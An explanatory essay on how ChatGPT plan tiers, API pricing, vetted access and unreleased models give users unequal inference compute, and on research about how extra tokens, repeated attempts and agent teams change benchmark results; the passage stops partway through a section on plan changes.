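# Unequal Access to AI Compute and What It Does to the Capabilities People Can Use

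## What the access gap is and who stands on each side of it

Companies that develop large AI models offer them on unequal terms. Some people use a free chatbot, and others pay a monthly fee for a stronger model. Businesses pay for that model by usage and buy as much as they can afford. A few organisations get models that the public cannot buy, and the developer's own staff may work with systems that nobody outside the company has used. An access tier is a class of users who get the same models, limits and features. The access gap between two users is the difference in which models they can use, how much computing the models can use for them, what outside material the models can search, and what data the models were trained on.

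Many people are on the lower tiers. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI put the weekly users of its ChatGPT product at 1 billion. OpenAI also sets out its terms for each plan, so it is a convenient example.

### Training, inference and tokens

A developer trains a model by having computers adjust an enormous number of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training text well. Later rounds of training shape how it follows instructions and works through problems. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task, and the computing this takes is called inference compute. The developer pays for a training run once and every user draws on the result, but each answer adds a new inference cost.

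Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rate of 100 tokens to 75 English words. A model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token takes another round of arithmetic through the model's parameters. Long outputs therefore cost the provider more than short ones, and large models generally cost more per token than small ones. Many current models generate pages of intermediate reasoning before the answer, which can make up most of the output. OpenAI hides these reasoning tokens from the user but bills them as output.

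OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its model for the most demanding work, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. At that rate, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens costs 1.6 cents. If the model first generates 50,000 reasoning tokens, the same answer costs about two dollars. GPT-6 Luna, a much lighter OpenAI model, costs $0.50 per million output tokens according to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026), so the same number of tokens would cost about two and a half cents, one-eightieth as much. These are the list prices customers pay, not OpenAI's own costs.

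A token budget is the number of tokens a system can use on one task before the operator stops it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a related limit of 128,000 output tokens per response. A long task can take many responses, so its token budget can be far larger.

Compute budgets affect what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a system's measured performance depends on the model, how much inference compute it gets and how that compute is divided. A plot of success rate against inference compute, here called a capability curve, shows more than any single score.

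*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) draws on earlier studies to suggest that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more compute in the initial phase of training. Ord argues that while progress came mostly from bigger training runs, rich and poor users could get the same quality of AI assistance for about a dollar a day. But customers can buy more inference compute for a single question. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most.

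### One question, six users

Suppose a chemist wants to know why a certain type of battery loses capacity early, which published explanation best fits the data, and what experiment would settle the matter. Answering well requires reading a lot, reanalyzing some of other people's measurements, and checking the work. Six people ask OpenAI's systems this question in early December 2026. The details of the chat plans come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

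- The free user gets GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model of its family, with a "Think" button that gives it more time.
- The $20 subscriber gets the stronger GPT-6 Sol at medium or high thinking levels, plus some use of Astra in ChatGPT Work, a separate part of the product for longer tasks.
- The top-plan subscriber can also choose GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra and, by OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, can put several agents (AI systems that carry out steps on their own) to work on parts of the question at once.
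- The company paying per token sets the model and the reasoning effort itself, up to a "max" level described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and can build its own team of agents around its own test data.
- The approved partner organisation may have a specialised or less restricted model that none of the first four can buy.
- The developer's own researcher may have a model that the company has not released, and runs it on the company's computing.

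The levels of access in this list can overlap. OpenAI said that many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), and a $20 subscriber can select the same model in ChatGPT Work. Employees and subscribers may therefore be using the same model for routine jobs, but employees have the advantage of something else to turn to when a job is hard.

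Four things vary between these users, including the model they use and the amount of inference compute, which depends on the thinking level and the use of agent teams.

Retrieval breadth is how much outside material a system can search and read while it works, from the open web to licensed and private collections. The battery company can give its agents years of unpublished test records, which the free user couldn't get with any subscription. Retrieval breadth also differs between plans. When OpenAI added connections to the file stores Box, Dropbox and SharePoint in September 2026, it listed every paid plan but not the free one.

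The last is training data scope, the range of material a model learned from, including anything a developer adds later for particular users. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, so a battery paper from June can affect the answer only if the system retrieves it or the user supplies it. Specialised models learn from more material in one field, sometimes at a higher price. On one OpenAI rate card, two Rosalind models cost $25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for the general-purpose GPT-6 Sol.

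### Price, permission and non-release

The first four users have different access because they have different budgets. With enough money, the free user could get the same access as any of the other three the same day.

Vetted access is access that a developer or a government gives only to people or organisations it has approved, and money does not guarantee approval. Developers can also restrict some uses of a product that customers have already paid for. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 arrived with a lower price for Astra and stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. A security firm may therefore pay less than before but find some of its work harder to do.

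Developers sometimes need a government's permission to give people access to a model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, rolls out GPT-5.6 model family* includes headlines reporting that OpenAI offered a limited preview of GPT-5.6 while it waited for the US government to sign off, and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began restoring two of them after the US lifted export controls.

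Non-release is the barrier around the sixth user. If a developer keeps a model for internal deployment, meaning use by its own staff, outsiders can't pay or apply for access, and they may not know the model exists.

Each barrier needs its own remedy. A subsidy would help the free user with the battery question but not the security firm. Some barriers also take longer to remove than others. A price can fall overnight, while an approval may depend on a review that the applicant cannot speed up.

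### Access, capability and outcomes

An access gap is a difference in the terms of service two users get. A capability gap is the resulting difference in what they can get done on the same task. An outcome gap is the difference this makes in the world, such as who publishes first, who wins the contract, or who gets the right treatment. People often assume that one gap implies the next, but that inference is unreliable.

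On an easy question, models in different access tiers can differ a great deal and still lead the user to the same decision. In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI compared two models' answers to someone who wanted to cycle across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, gave a long reply with bullet points and a warning about coastal mist. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model for paying users, answered briefly. OpenAI reasonably preferred the brief answer, but both models told the cyclist to expect a dry ride with a headwind.

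The same announcement covers harder prompts, on financial, medical and legal matters that called for factual detail. OpenAI found that responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna, the free model, than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. For every 100 faulty responses from the old model, Luna would therefore give about 38 and Sol about 32, so a free user gets a faulty answer about a fifth more often than a subscriber. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's output at $20 per million tokens and Luna's at $1.20, so an almost seventeenfold difference in price went with a rather modest difference in errors. OpenAI's test was internal and measured only factual reliability, and it gives little evidence about open-ended research.

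Some models also score almost the same on more demanding work. Newsroom America reported that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost.

The gap can still be real. As rules of thumb, Ord suggests that extra inference compute is worth using on tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning and on tasks that take people a long time. It might make sense to use a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and nothing extra on an intuitive one. The battery question meets both criteria, while the bike ride meets neither, so we should expect the six users' answers to diverge on the battery question.

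Whether better answers lead to better results also depends on what users can do with them. Suppose the top-plan subscriber gets an excellent design for the decisive battery experiment but has no laboratory, while the $20 subscriber gets a mediocre design and has a laboratory. The second chemist may well publish first. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that even with equal formal access to AI agents, users benefit unequally because they differ in domain knowledge, in how they oversee the agents, and in how well the agents fit into their work.

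Outcomes can also differ more than capabilities do. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to negotiate and bid against each other on their users' behalf, and expect the party with the weaker agent to get worse terms. In a contest, a party with a slight advantage can win everything, so a capability gap that would hardly matter to two chemists working separately could matter a good deal to two firms bidding for one contract.

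### Compute per task and compute per month

"More compute" can mean more computation on each question or a larger number of questions. Providers sell both in their plans, and their advertising does not always make clear which one the customer is buying.

Two older OpenAI plans show the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, from the time of GPT-5.2, describes a plan with ten times as many messages as the free tier on a quick-response model. The more expensive Plus plan promised deeper reasoning. A Go subscriber could ask about the battery all day, but every answer would come from the quick-response model.

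The free tier later moved the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats on Luna, and The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described the trade as more chats but a weaker model. (Weaker than the model for subscribers, presumably: by OpenAI's error figures Luna is more reliable than GPT-5.5 Instant.)

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three top-end plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The $200 plan includes more usage than the $100 one, and the $500 plan includes the most, along with a speed setting called Ultrafast that uses up the allowance eight times as quickly. All three include Pro models, so the extra $400 a month for the top plan buys more usage and speed but not better answers.

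The company paying per token can spend less over the year than a heavy user on the $500 plan while giving each question far more computing. It might, for example, ask Astra one question a month at maximum effort with a team of agents.

The two quantities affect each other. On the $200 plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro drops automatically to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level, which gives weaker answers. A user with allowance to spare can ask the same question ten times and keep the best reply, but this helps only if they can tell which reply is best. Sharp and colleagues also note that when several agents are very similar, their outputs overlap, and the returns from adding more can fall sharply.

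### Money, approval and hardware

"Well-resourced" covers at least money, approval and ownership of hardware, and many actors have one without the others, so the label doesn't divide the six users into two clear groups. A hedge fund can buy any amount of Astra but has no claim to a restricted security model. A small team that maintains widely used software might be approved for that model but struggle to pay to run it for long.

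Hardware is the least visible of these to an ordinary subscriber, because the provider supplies it. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable machines. A university with its own cluster of AI chips can run such a model all night without a subscription or anyone's approval, while a student who downloads the same file to a laptop may be unable to run it at a useful speed, or at all. Ord pointed out that the more a model's ability depends on inference compute, the less useful a free download is, since the user has to supply that compute. Sharp and colleagues add that the user also needs engineering skill.

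Owning hardware or being able to reserve it also helps determine who can build and inspect the strongest models. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), high fixed costs favour firms that can finance large projects themselves or book scarce capacity years ahead. Research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge those firms' claims about their systems. A professor in such a group can have a $500 subscription and use it well without being able to check how the model came to perform as it does.

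## How more inference compute produces better results

A user with a bigger token budget can let a model work longer on one attempt at a task, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling, though later work usually calls the first "serial". Raising the thinking level in ChatGPT mostly lengthens the attempt. The company that pays per token can do that too, but can also run the battery question a hundred times overnight and compare the answers.

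### One long attempt

A model generates each token from all the text before it, so it can use what it has already written as scratch paper. It can write down a plan, carry out the first step and use the result in the next. An agent can also run a program or open a document between steps, and the result becomes part of the text it continues from.

On the battery question, an agent might copy capacity measurements from four papers, write a script that fits an ageing model to them, and get an absurd curve. If it has tokens left, it can look for the cause, find that one paper reports capacity per gram and the others per cell, convert the figures, and run the script again. If it runs out of tokens after the first fit, it has to use the absurd curve or answer without a fitted model.

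The amount of text a model can take in at once also limits very long attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, uses context compaction to get around this limit. When the text passes 130,000 tokens, a summary generated by the model replaces the earlier part. The agent can then continue for millions of tokens, but it loses whatever the summary left out.

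Longer reasoning seems to help less than reasoning combined with feedback. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several strategies at equal token budgets on 15 hard coding tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. With 1,000 tokens, a single stretch of reasoning solved 60% of the tasks, and a loop of drafting, getting feedback and revising solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the single stretch solved 73% and the loop 93%, and with 20,000 the loop solved nearly all of them. The test was small, and the gap at 5,000 tokens was only three tasks.

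### Many attempts, and the problem of choosing

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. The probability that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so 20 attempts include at least one success about 64% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 99%.

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because a model that misreads a problem once tends to misread it again. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that the correlation between errors seemed to depend on the model and the task, not on how many tokens the model could spend on reasoning. Longer reasoning may therefore do little to make the attempts more varied.

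An average success rate of 5% can also include problems of very different difficulty. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set on any attempt and never solves the other half, it will solve about 44% of the set with 20 attempts per problem and about 50% with 100, after which more attempts add nothing. Real problem sets don't divide this neatly, but *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling* describes the same tendency. When a system keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, the number of problems solved grows more slowly than the number of attempts.

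The 64% is also only the chance that at least one of the hundred answers is correct, and someone still has to find it. A user who picks an answer at random has a 5% chance of getting a correct one, the same as with a single attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests, or a mathematician whose proofs a computer can check, can have the computer pick. The chemist has a hundred explanations of why the battery fades and can test them only in the laboratory.

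When most attempts are wrong, an imperfect checker can accept more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. In a hundred attempts, the checker would accept about 5 correct answers and 9 or 10 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers would be correct. A thousand attempts would produce more accepted answers, but the share that are correct would stay the same. A checker that accepted only one in a hundred wrong answers would raise that share to 84%.

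Without a checker, the user can keep the most common answer, a method called majority voting. This works well when the model's wrong answers vary, but poorly when it keeps repeating the same one.

Models can judge their own work to some extent. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system in which one agent reviews other agents' candidate solutions. The reviewer is instructed to keep going if it has any doubt, because the other agents tend to give high ratings to solutions that contain a subtle error. AISI normally credited a run if any of its answers was correct. When it counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. In a small pilot, a model that picked among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

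### Dividing a fixed budget

AISI also tested how best to divide a fixed number of tokens. It compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any attempt got it right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the ten short attempts solved 61% and the long one solved 42%. The gap was smaller on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems (65% to 63%), and on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents make changes to real software (70% to 67%).

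The exam questions need no tools and little groundwork, so a short attempt can reach an answer. An agent working on software has to read the code before changing it, and a short attempt may end before the agent has changed anything. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the token budget into ten attempts improved results only when the total was at least 23 million tokens. AISI's counting rule also favors the short attempts, because it assumes that somebody can tell which of the ten succeeded. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget than older ones did.

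For some coding work, repeated independent attempts achieve higher accuracy for the same cost than an agent working through the problem. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) found this on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The difference from the result in *Interaction Scaling* may partly reflect the type of problem, since contest problems are short and self-contained. *Interaction Scaling* also found that separate attempts did better at the smallest budget, where picking the best of several scored 80% and the feedback loop scored 58%.

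Agent teams, like those GPT-6 Pro can use, divide a task instead of repeating it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from Google Research, reports that a team with a central coordinator improved performance by 80.9% on work that splits easily, such as financial reasoning. On tasks where each step of reasoning depends on the last, every kind of team reduced performance, by 39% to 70%. A team would probably help a top-plan subscriber read thirty battery papers, but it might well make a long derivation worse.

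### The capability curve

To plot success rate against inference compute, AISI lets every attempt run to a high limit and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The height of the curve at a budget of B tokens is then

C(B) = attempts that succeeded within B tokens ÷ all attempts.

A single set of ten-million-token runs therefore supplies every point on the curve up to ten million tokens. (For tasks with partial credit, AISI averages the scores instead.) The compute axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount.

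OpenAI made charts of this kind well known in late 2024 with its reasoning models o1 and o3. In an essay listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord later argued that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from using far more compute each time a model runs.

The curve can never go down, because a correct answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. The curve therefore overstates performance at large budgets for a user who can't tell which answer was right. It may also understate performance at small budgets. An agent that AISI counts as having failed at one million tokens had an allowance of ten million, and might have hurried if given less. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, notes the same limitation in its own curves, which record when runs succeeded, not how the agent would do if told to keep to each budget.

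### How large the gains are

AISI's main study tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those attempts it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct. It received no feedback in the other five. The table compares scores at the budget evaluators usually allow (the top of the range where budgets vary) with scores at AISI's much higher limit.

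| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
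| HealthBench | Hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. With the average gain, a model that scored 30% on Humanity's Last Exam at the usual budget would score about 42% at the higher one. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because AISI used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

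The budget increases in the table vary widely, from about a third for TerminalBench to 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam. Per tenfold increase, the gain works out to about 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The TerminalBench rate is extrapolated from a small increase, but it suggests that command-line work responds to compute more than the table implies.

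AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this work, starts from a smaller budget and reports larger gains. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the limit was 5 million, the gain was about 22%. AISI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The 22% has to be relative, because the main study found an average gain of only 11.9 points over a wider range of budgets. The 25% is probably relative too, which would mean a model's score rising from 48% to 60%, a gain of 12 points.

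The largest gains come from cyber tests. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated networks, the larger of which has 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 59% must be a relative gain, because the strongest model averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens. Adding 59 percentage points, or 19 steps, would bring it to almost 29, but the best single run in the study reached 22. A relative gain of 59% would bring that model's average to between 15 and 16 steps.

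Model choice mattered even more than token budget. At 10 million tokens, the oldest model averaged 1.7 steps, and the newest, released a year and a half later, averaged almost six times as many. Using ten times the tokens multiplied the number of steps by 1.6 at best. A user with an old model and a large budget would still have done worse than one with the newest model and a modest budget.

AISI also reports results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. On a set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. With twenty times the tokens, the sevenfold increase was in task length, not success rate.

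The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate because it comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task tested. That task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks used by METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons. They found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, the increase from 2 hours to 14 is in the range where longer tasks are indeed harder.

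### Why longer tasks need more tokens

A longer task has more steps, which use more tokens and give an agent more chances to fail. Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for every minute the task would take a person. If an agent has an even chance of getting through each hour's worth of work, it will finish an eight-hour job once in 256 attempts on average. If it can check its work every hour and redo the part that failed, it needs an average of two tries for each hour's worth of work. The job then uses about sixteen hours' worth of tokens, which is twice as many as one complete attempt but far fewer than 256.

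An agent works in rounds, and in each round the model rereads the record of the task so far, which adds to the compute it uses. If every round adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model will have read 55,000 tokens after 10 rounds and about 5 million after 100, or about 90 times as many. Compacting the record limits this growth. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which ran 27 models on 191 tasks, found that token use grew faster than the number of rounds for every model. At the typical rate, ten times the rounds took about 47 times the tokens.

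AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens, following a power law, in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of the other. AISI gives the exponent as roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't make clear which quantity it applies to. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions.

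The examples fit only if human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. Going from a minute to an hour then multiplies the tokens by between 60 and about 350, which can take them from the high thousands to the low millions. If tokens instead grew as human time to that power, they would multiply by only 18 to 60, which is too little to turn thousands into millions. The horizon estimates also support the first reading, since a sevenfold increase in task length for twenty times the tokens implies an exponent of about 0.65. So tokens probably grow faster than human time, although AISI describes them as growing in proportion to it and lists the detailed work as forthcoming.

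Mathematical puzzles seem to behave differently. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the number of tokens models generated per correct answer with the times of the fastest human solvers. For most models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the number of tokens grew more slowly than human time. The models were limited on harder puzzles by a falling success rate rather than by the number of tokens each correct answer took. The study covered only puzzles that a model already solved fairly reliably, and it counted only generated tokens, whereas AISI's budgets also include everything the model reads. Rereading might account for much of the disagreement between the two sets of results.

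How long a single task takes a person is a poor guide to how many tokens an AI agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) looked at 500 coding tasks that experts had sorted by difficulty. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Longer tasks do tend to use more tokens when the tasks range from minutes to days, but this trend largely disappears among tasks that take an afternoon or less.

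Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that discussions of returns to compute often confuse paying more to do better on the same task with paying more because the task is larger. In the second case, the cost can stay a constant fraction of what a person would charge. The distinction matters for the access gap because a user with a small token budget may get slightly worse answers to ordinary questions but be unable to finish a long job at all. No tested model could complete AISI's 32-step network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

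### Where extra compute stops helping

The clearest plateau was on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and hundreds of times more compute added almost nothing. AISI suggests that the answers may depend on what a model knows, which thinking for longer can't change, or that the grading model could not tell a good answer from a better one. The models had no tools, so AISI did not measure how they would do if they could look things up. They could produce better answers, though, because when AISI let them submit repeatedly and counted the best attempt, the share that passed its threshold rose by 14 percentage points.

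Additional attempts help much more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when they didn't. Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 2% because it ran out of tokens. ChatGPT likewise isn't told whether its answer is correct when someone asks it a hard academic question. The company with its own battery records is better off because its agents can test each explanation against data they have not yet used.

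Weaker models often stop benefiting from additional inference compute. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in AISI's study levelled off sooner than the newer ones, which generally kept improving. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed on a cyber benchmark, but doubling the limit made a negligible difference.

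A model can use many tokens because it is stuck. For all 27 models in *Beyond Task Success*, failed runs took more rounds than successful ones, typically about twice as many. On the server-repair tasks in *SREGym* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent used the most tokens but solved fewer problems than Anthropic's Claude Code.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, finds that results plateau for models from every release period, but that newer models can make use of more inference compute before they plateau. MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. Ten times more inference compute is therefore equivalent to about five times more training compute, in the middle of the range of three to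 ten that Ord suggested.

Even where more compute keeps improving results, each gain of the same size requires more compute than the last. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive it from theory. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, a bit over five points per doubling, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens, as many as it took to reach 30%.

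For a human software engineer, by contrast, an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job, as Ord points out. METR (2026) expects returns to spending to flatten faster for agents than for people on most current tasks, but says this could change.

Recent models still gain from extra effort. In *OpenRUA*, GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of robot tasks at medium effort and 69% at high effort. Each setting had 200 trials, so the difference is 13 successes, and some of that could be luck.

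On open-ended research, a large budget may improve results very little. The Decoder describes a METR test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 each to spend. They started from a version that human contributors had already optimised heavily, and they managed only small further improvements. People had already found the easier gains, but the models could measure the speed of every change they tried, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the result. The models may have lacked good ideas. METR's interviews with human contributors suggest that good ideas are hard for people to find too, since most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

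Irregular uses the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to judge when to stop. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. The measured costs followed this pattern on the difficult cyber tasks that AISI and Irregular examined.

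## How subscriptions and prices divide inference compute

A company that pays per token can track a run's cost and stop it when more tokens no longer seem worth the price. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee and doesn't see the cost of each answer, so the developer has to decide how much inference compute the fee covers. OpenAI does this by choosing which model each plan gets, how long the model can reason, how much a user can do in a few hours or a week, and how fast answers arrive.

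### What each ChatGPT plan includes

The table lists OpenAI's terms in late November and early December 2026. The $8 price for Go comes from Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shares one allowance with ChatGPT Work, and OpenAI meters ordinary Chat separately.

| Plan | Monthly price | Main model in Chat | Highest setting in Chat | Work and Codex |
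|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | "Think" button, still on Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | "Think" button, still on Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | High | Sol and Astra, with five-hour and weekly limits |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro | Sol and Astra, no five-hour limit |
| Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro | Larger allowance, Ultrafast speed for one model |
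| Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro | Largest allowance, Ultrafast for more models |
| Business Standard | Per seat | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro, 15 messages a month | About the same five-hour limits as Plus |
| Business Premium | Per seat | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro, 50 messages a week | Larger allowance than Standard |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro | Often billed by credits or tokens |

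OpenAI offered the same models and thinking levels in Chat in late October. It put its newer GPT-6.2 models in Work and Codex instead, and by late November it offered GPT-6.2 in Chat only as a preview for some Enterprise customers.

A plan can give generous access to one feature and limited access to another. A Business Standard seat comes with the thinking levels of a Pro plan but roughly the coding allowance of Plus. Free users get Luna in Chat but Terra in Codex, and Terra's output costs ten times as much per token. A free user with the battery question might therefore do better to put the measurements in a folder and ask Codex, while the limited free allowance lasts.

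### Models, thinking time and allowances

OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber's five-hour allowance in Work and Codex covers 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 150 to GPT-6 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because some messages require only a small edit while others start a long job. A weekly limit also applies, and a subscriber who reaches it has to wait, buy more usage or pay for an early reset.

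Higher thinking levels use up the allowance faster, and OpenAI warns that they don't always give a better result. It also says that Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort. Similarly, in AISI's cyber tests, switching to a newer model helped more than using ten times as many tokens. A Plus subscriber with one hard question may therefore do better with a short run on Astra than a long one on Sol.

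OpenAI's customers pay more for extra thinking if they are billed by the token, but not necessarily if they are billed by the message. Business and Enterprise customers on credit-based pricing pay 10 credits for a Chat message to GPT-6 Sol, whether the thinking level is Medium, High or Extra High, so they have no financial reason to choose a lower level. A message to GPT-6 Pro costs 50 credits. OpenAI charges either 200 credits or $8 for a million input tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes a credit worth about 4 cents. At that rate, a Sol message costs about 40 cents and a Pro message about $2.

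### Fallback, speed and rate limits

When a user runs out of allowance for the best model, ChatGPT refuses further messages in some cases and switches to a weaker model in others. On Pro 200, the automatic fallback from GPT-6 Pro isn't always the strongest model still available. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro has its own daily allowance on that plan, but the subscriber may have to select it manually. Someone who doesn't know this can get weaker answers than the plan allows. On Pro 100, the two Pro models share one weekly allowance, so a subscriber who uses it up can't switch to the other Pro model.

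In September 2026 OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro users of its voice feature to a smaller model when they reached their limit. A hard stop is more annoying than an automatic switch, but the user knows it has happened. If the model changes in the middle of a long conversation, the user may rely on the smaller model's answers as much as on the earlier ones.

Faster modes also use up a subscriber's allowance more quickly. Fast mode draws on a Pro subscriber's allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, according to OpenAI, and a subscriber who always ran GPT-6 Astra on Ultrafast would get an eighth as much work from the same plan. In return, subscribers can fit in more rounds of work before a deadline.

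Programmers who use a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests directly, pay per token and have no monthly allowance. Providers usually set rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account can send each minute. These limits matter most to people who want many runs at once. With a cap of 2 million tokens a minute, a single 100-million-token run could finish in 50 minutes if the model were fast enough, but a hundred of them would take at least 83 hours. Large customers can often avoid such caps. For example, OpenAI sets no fixed rate limits in ChatGPT for Enterprise workspaces on flexible credit pricing.

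### The $500 plan and the cut that OpenAI reversed

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched the $500 plan and said it would halve the Work and Codex usage on the $200 plan from 30 October without changing that plan's price (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*).

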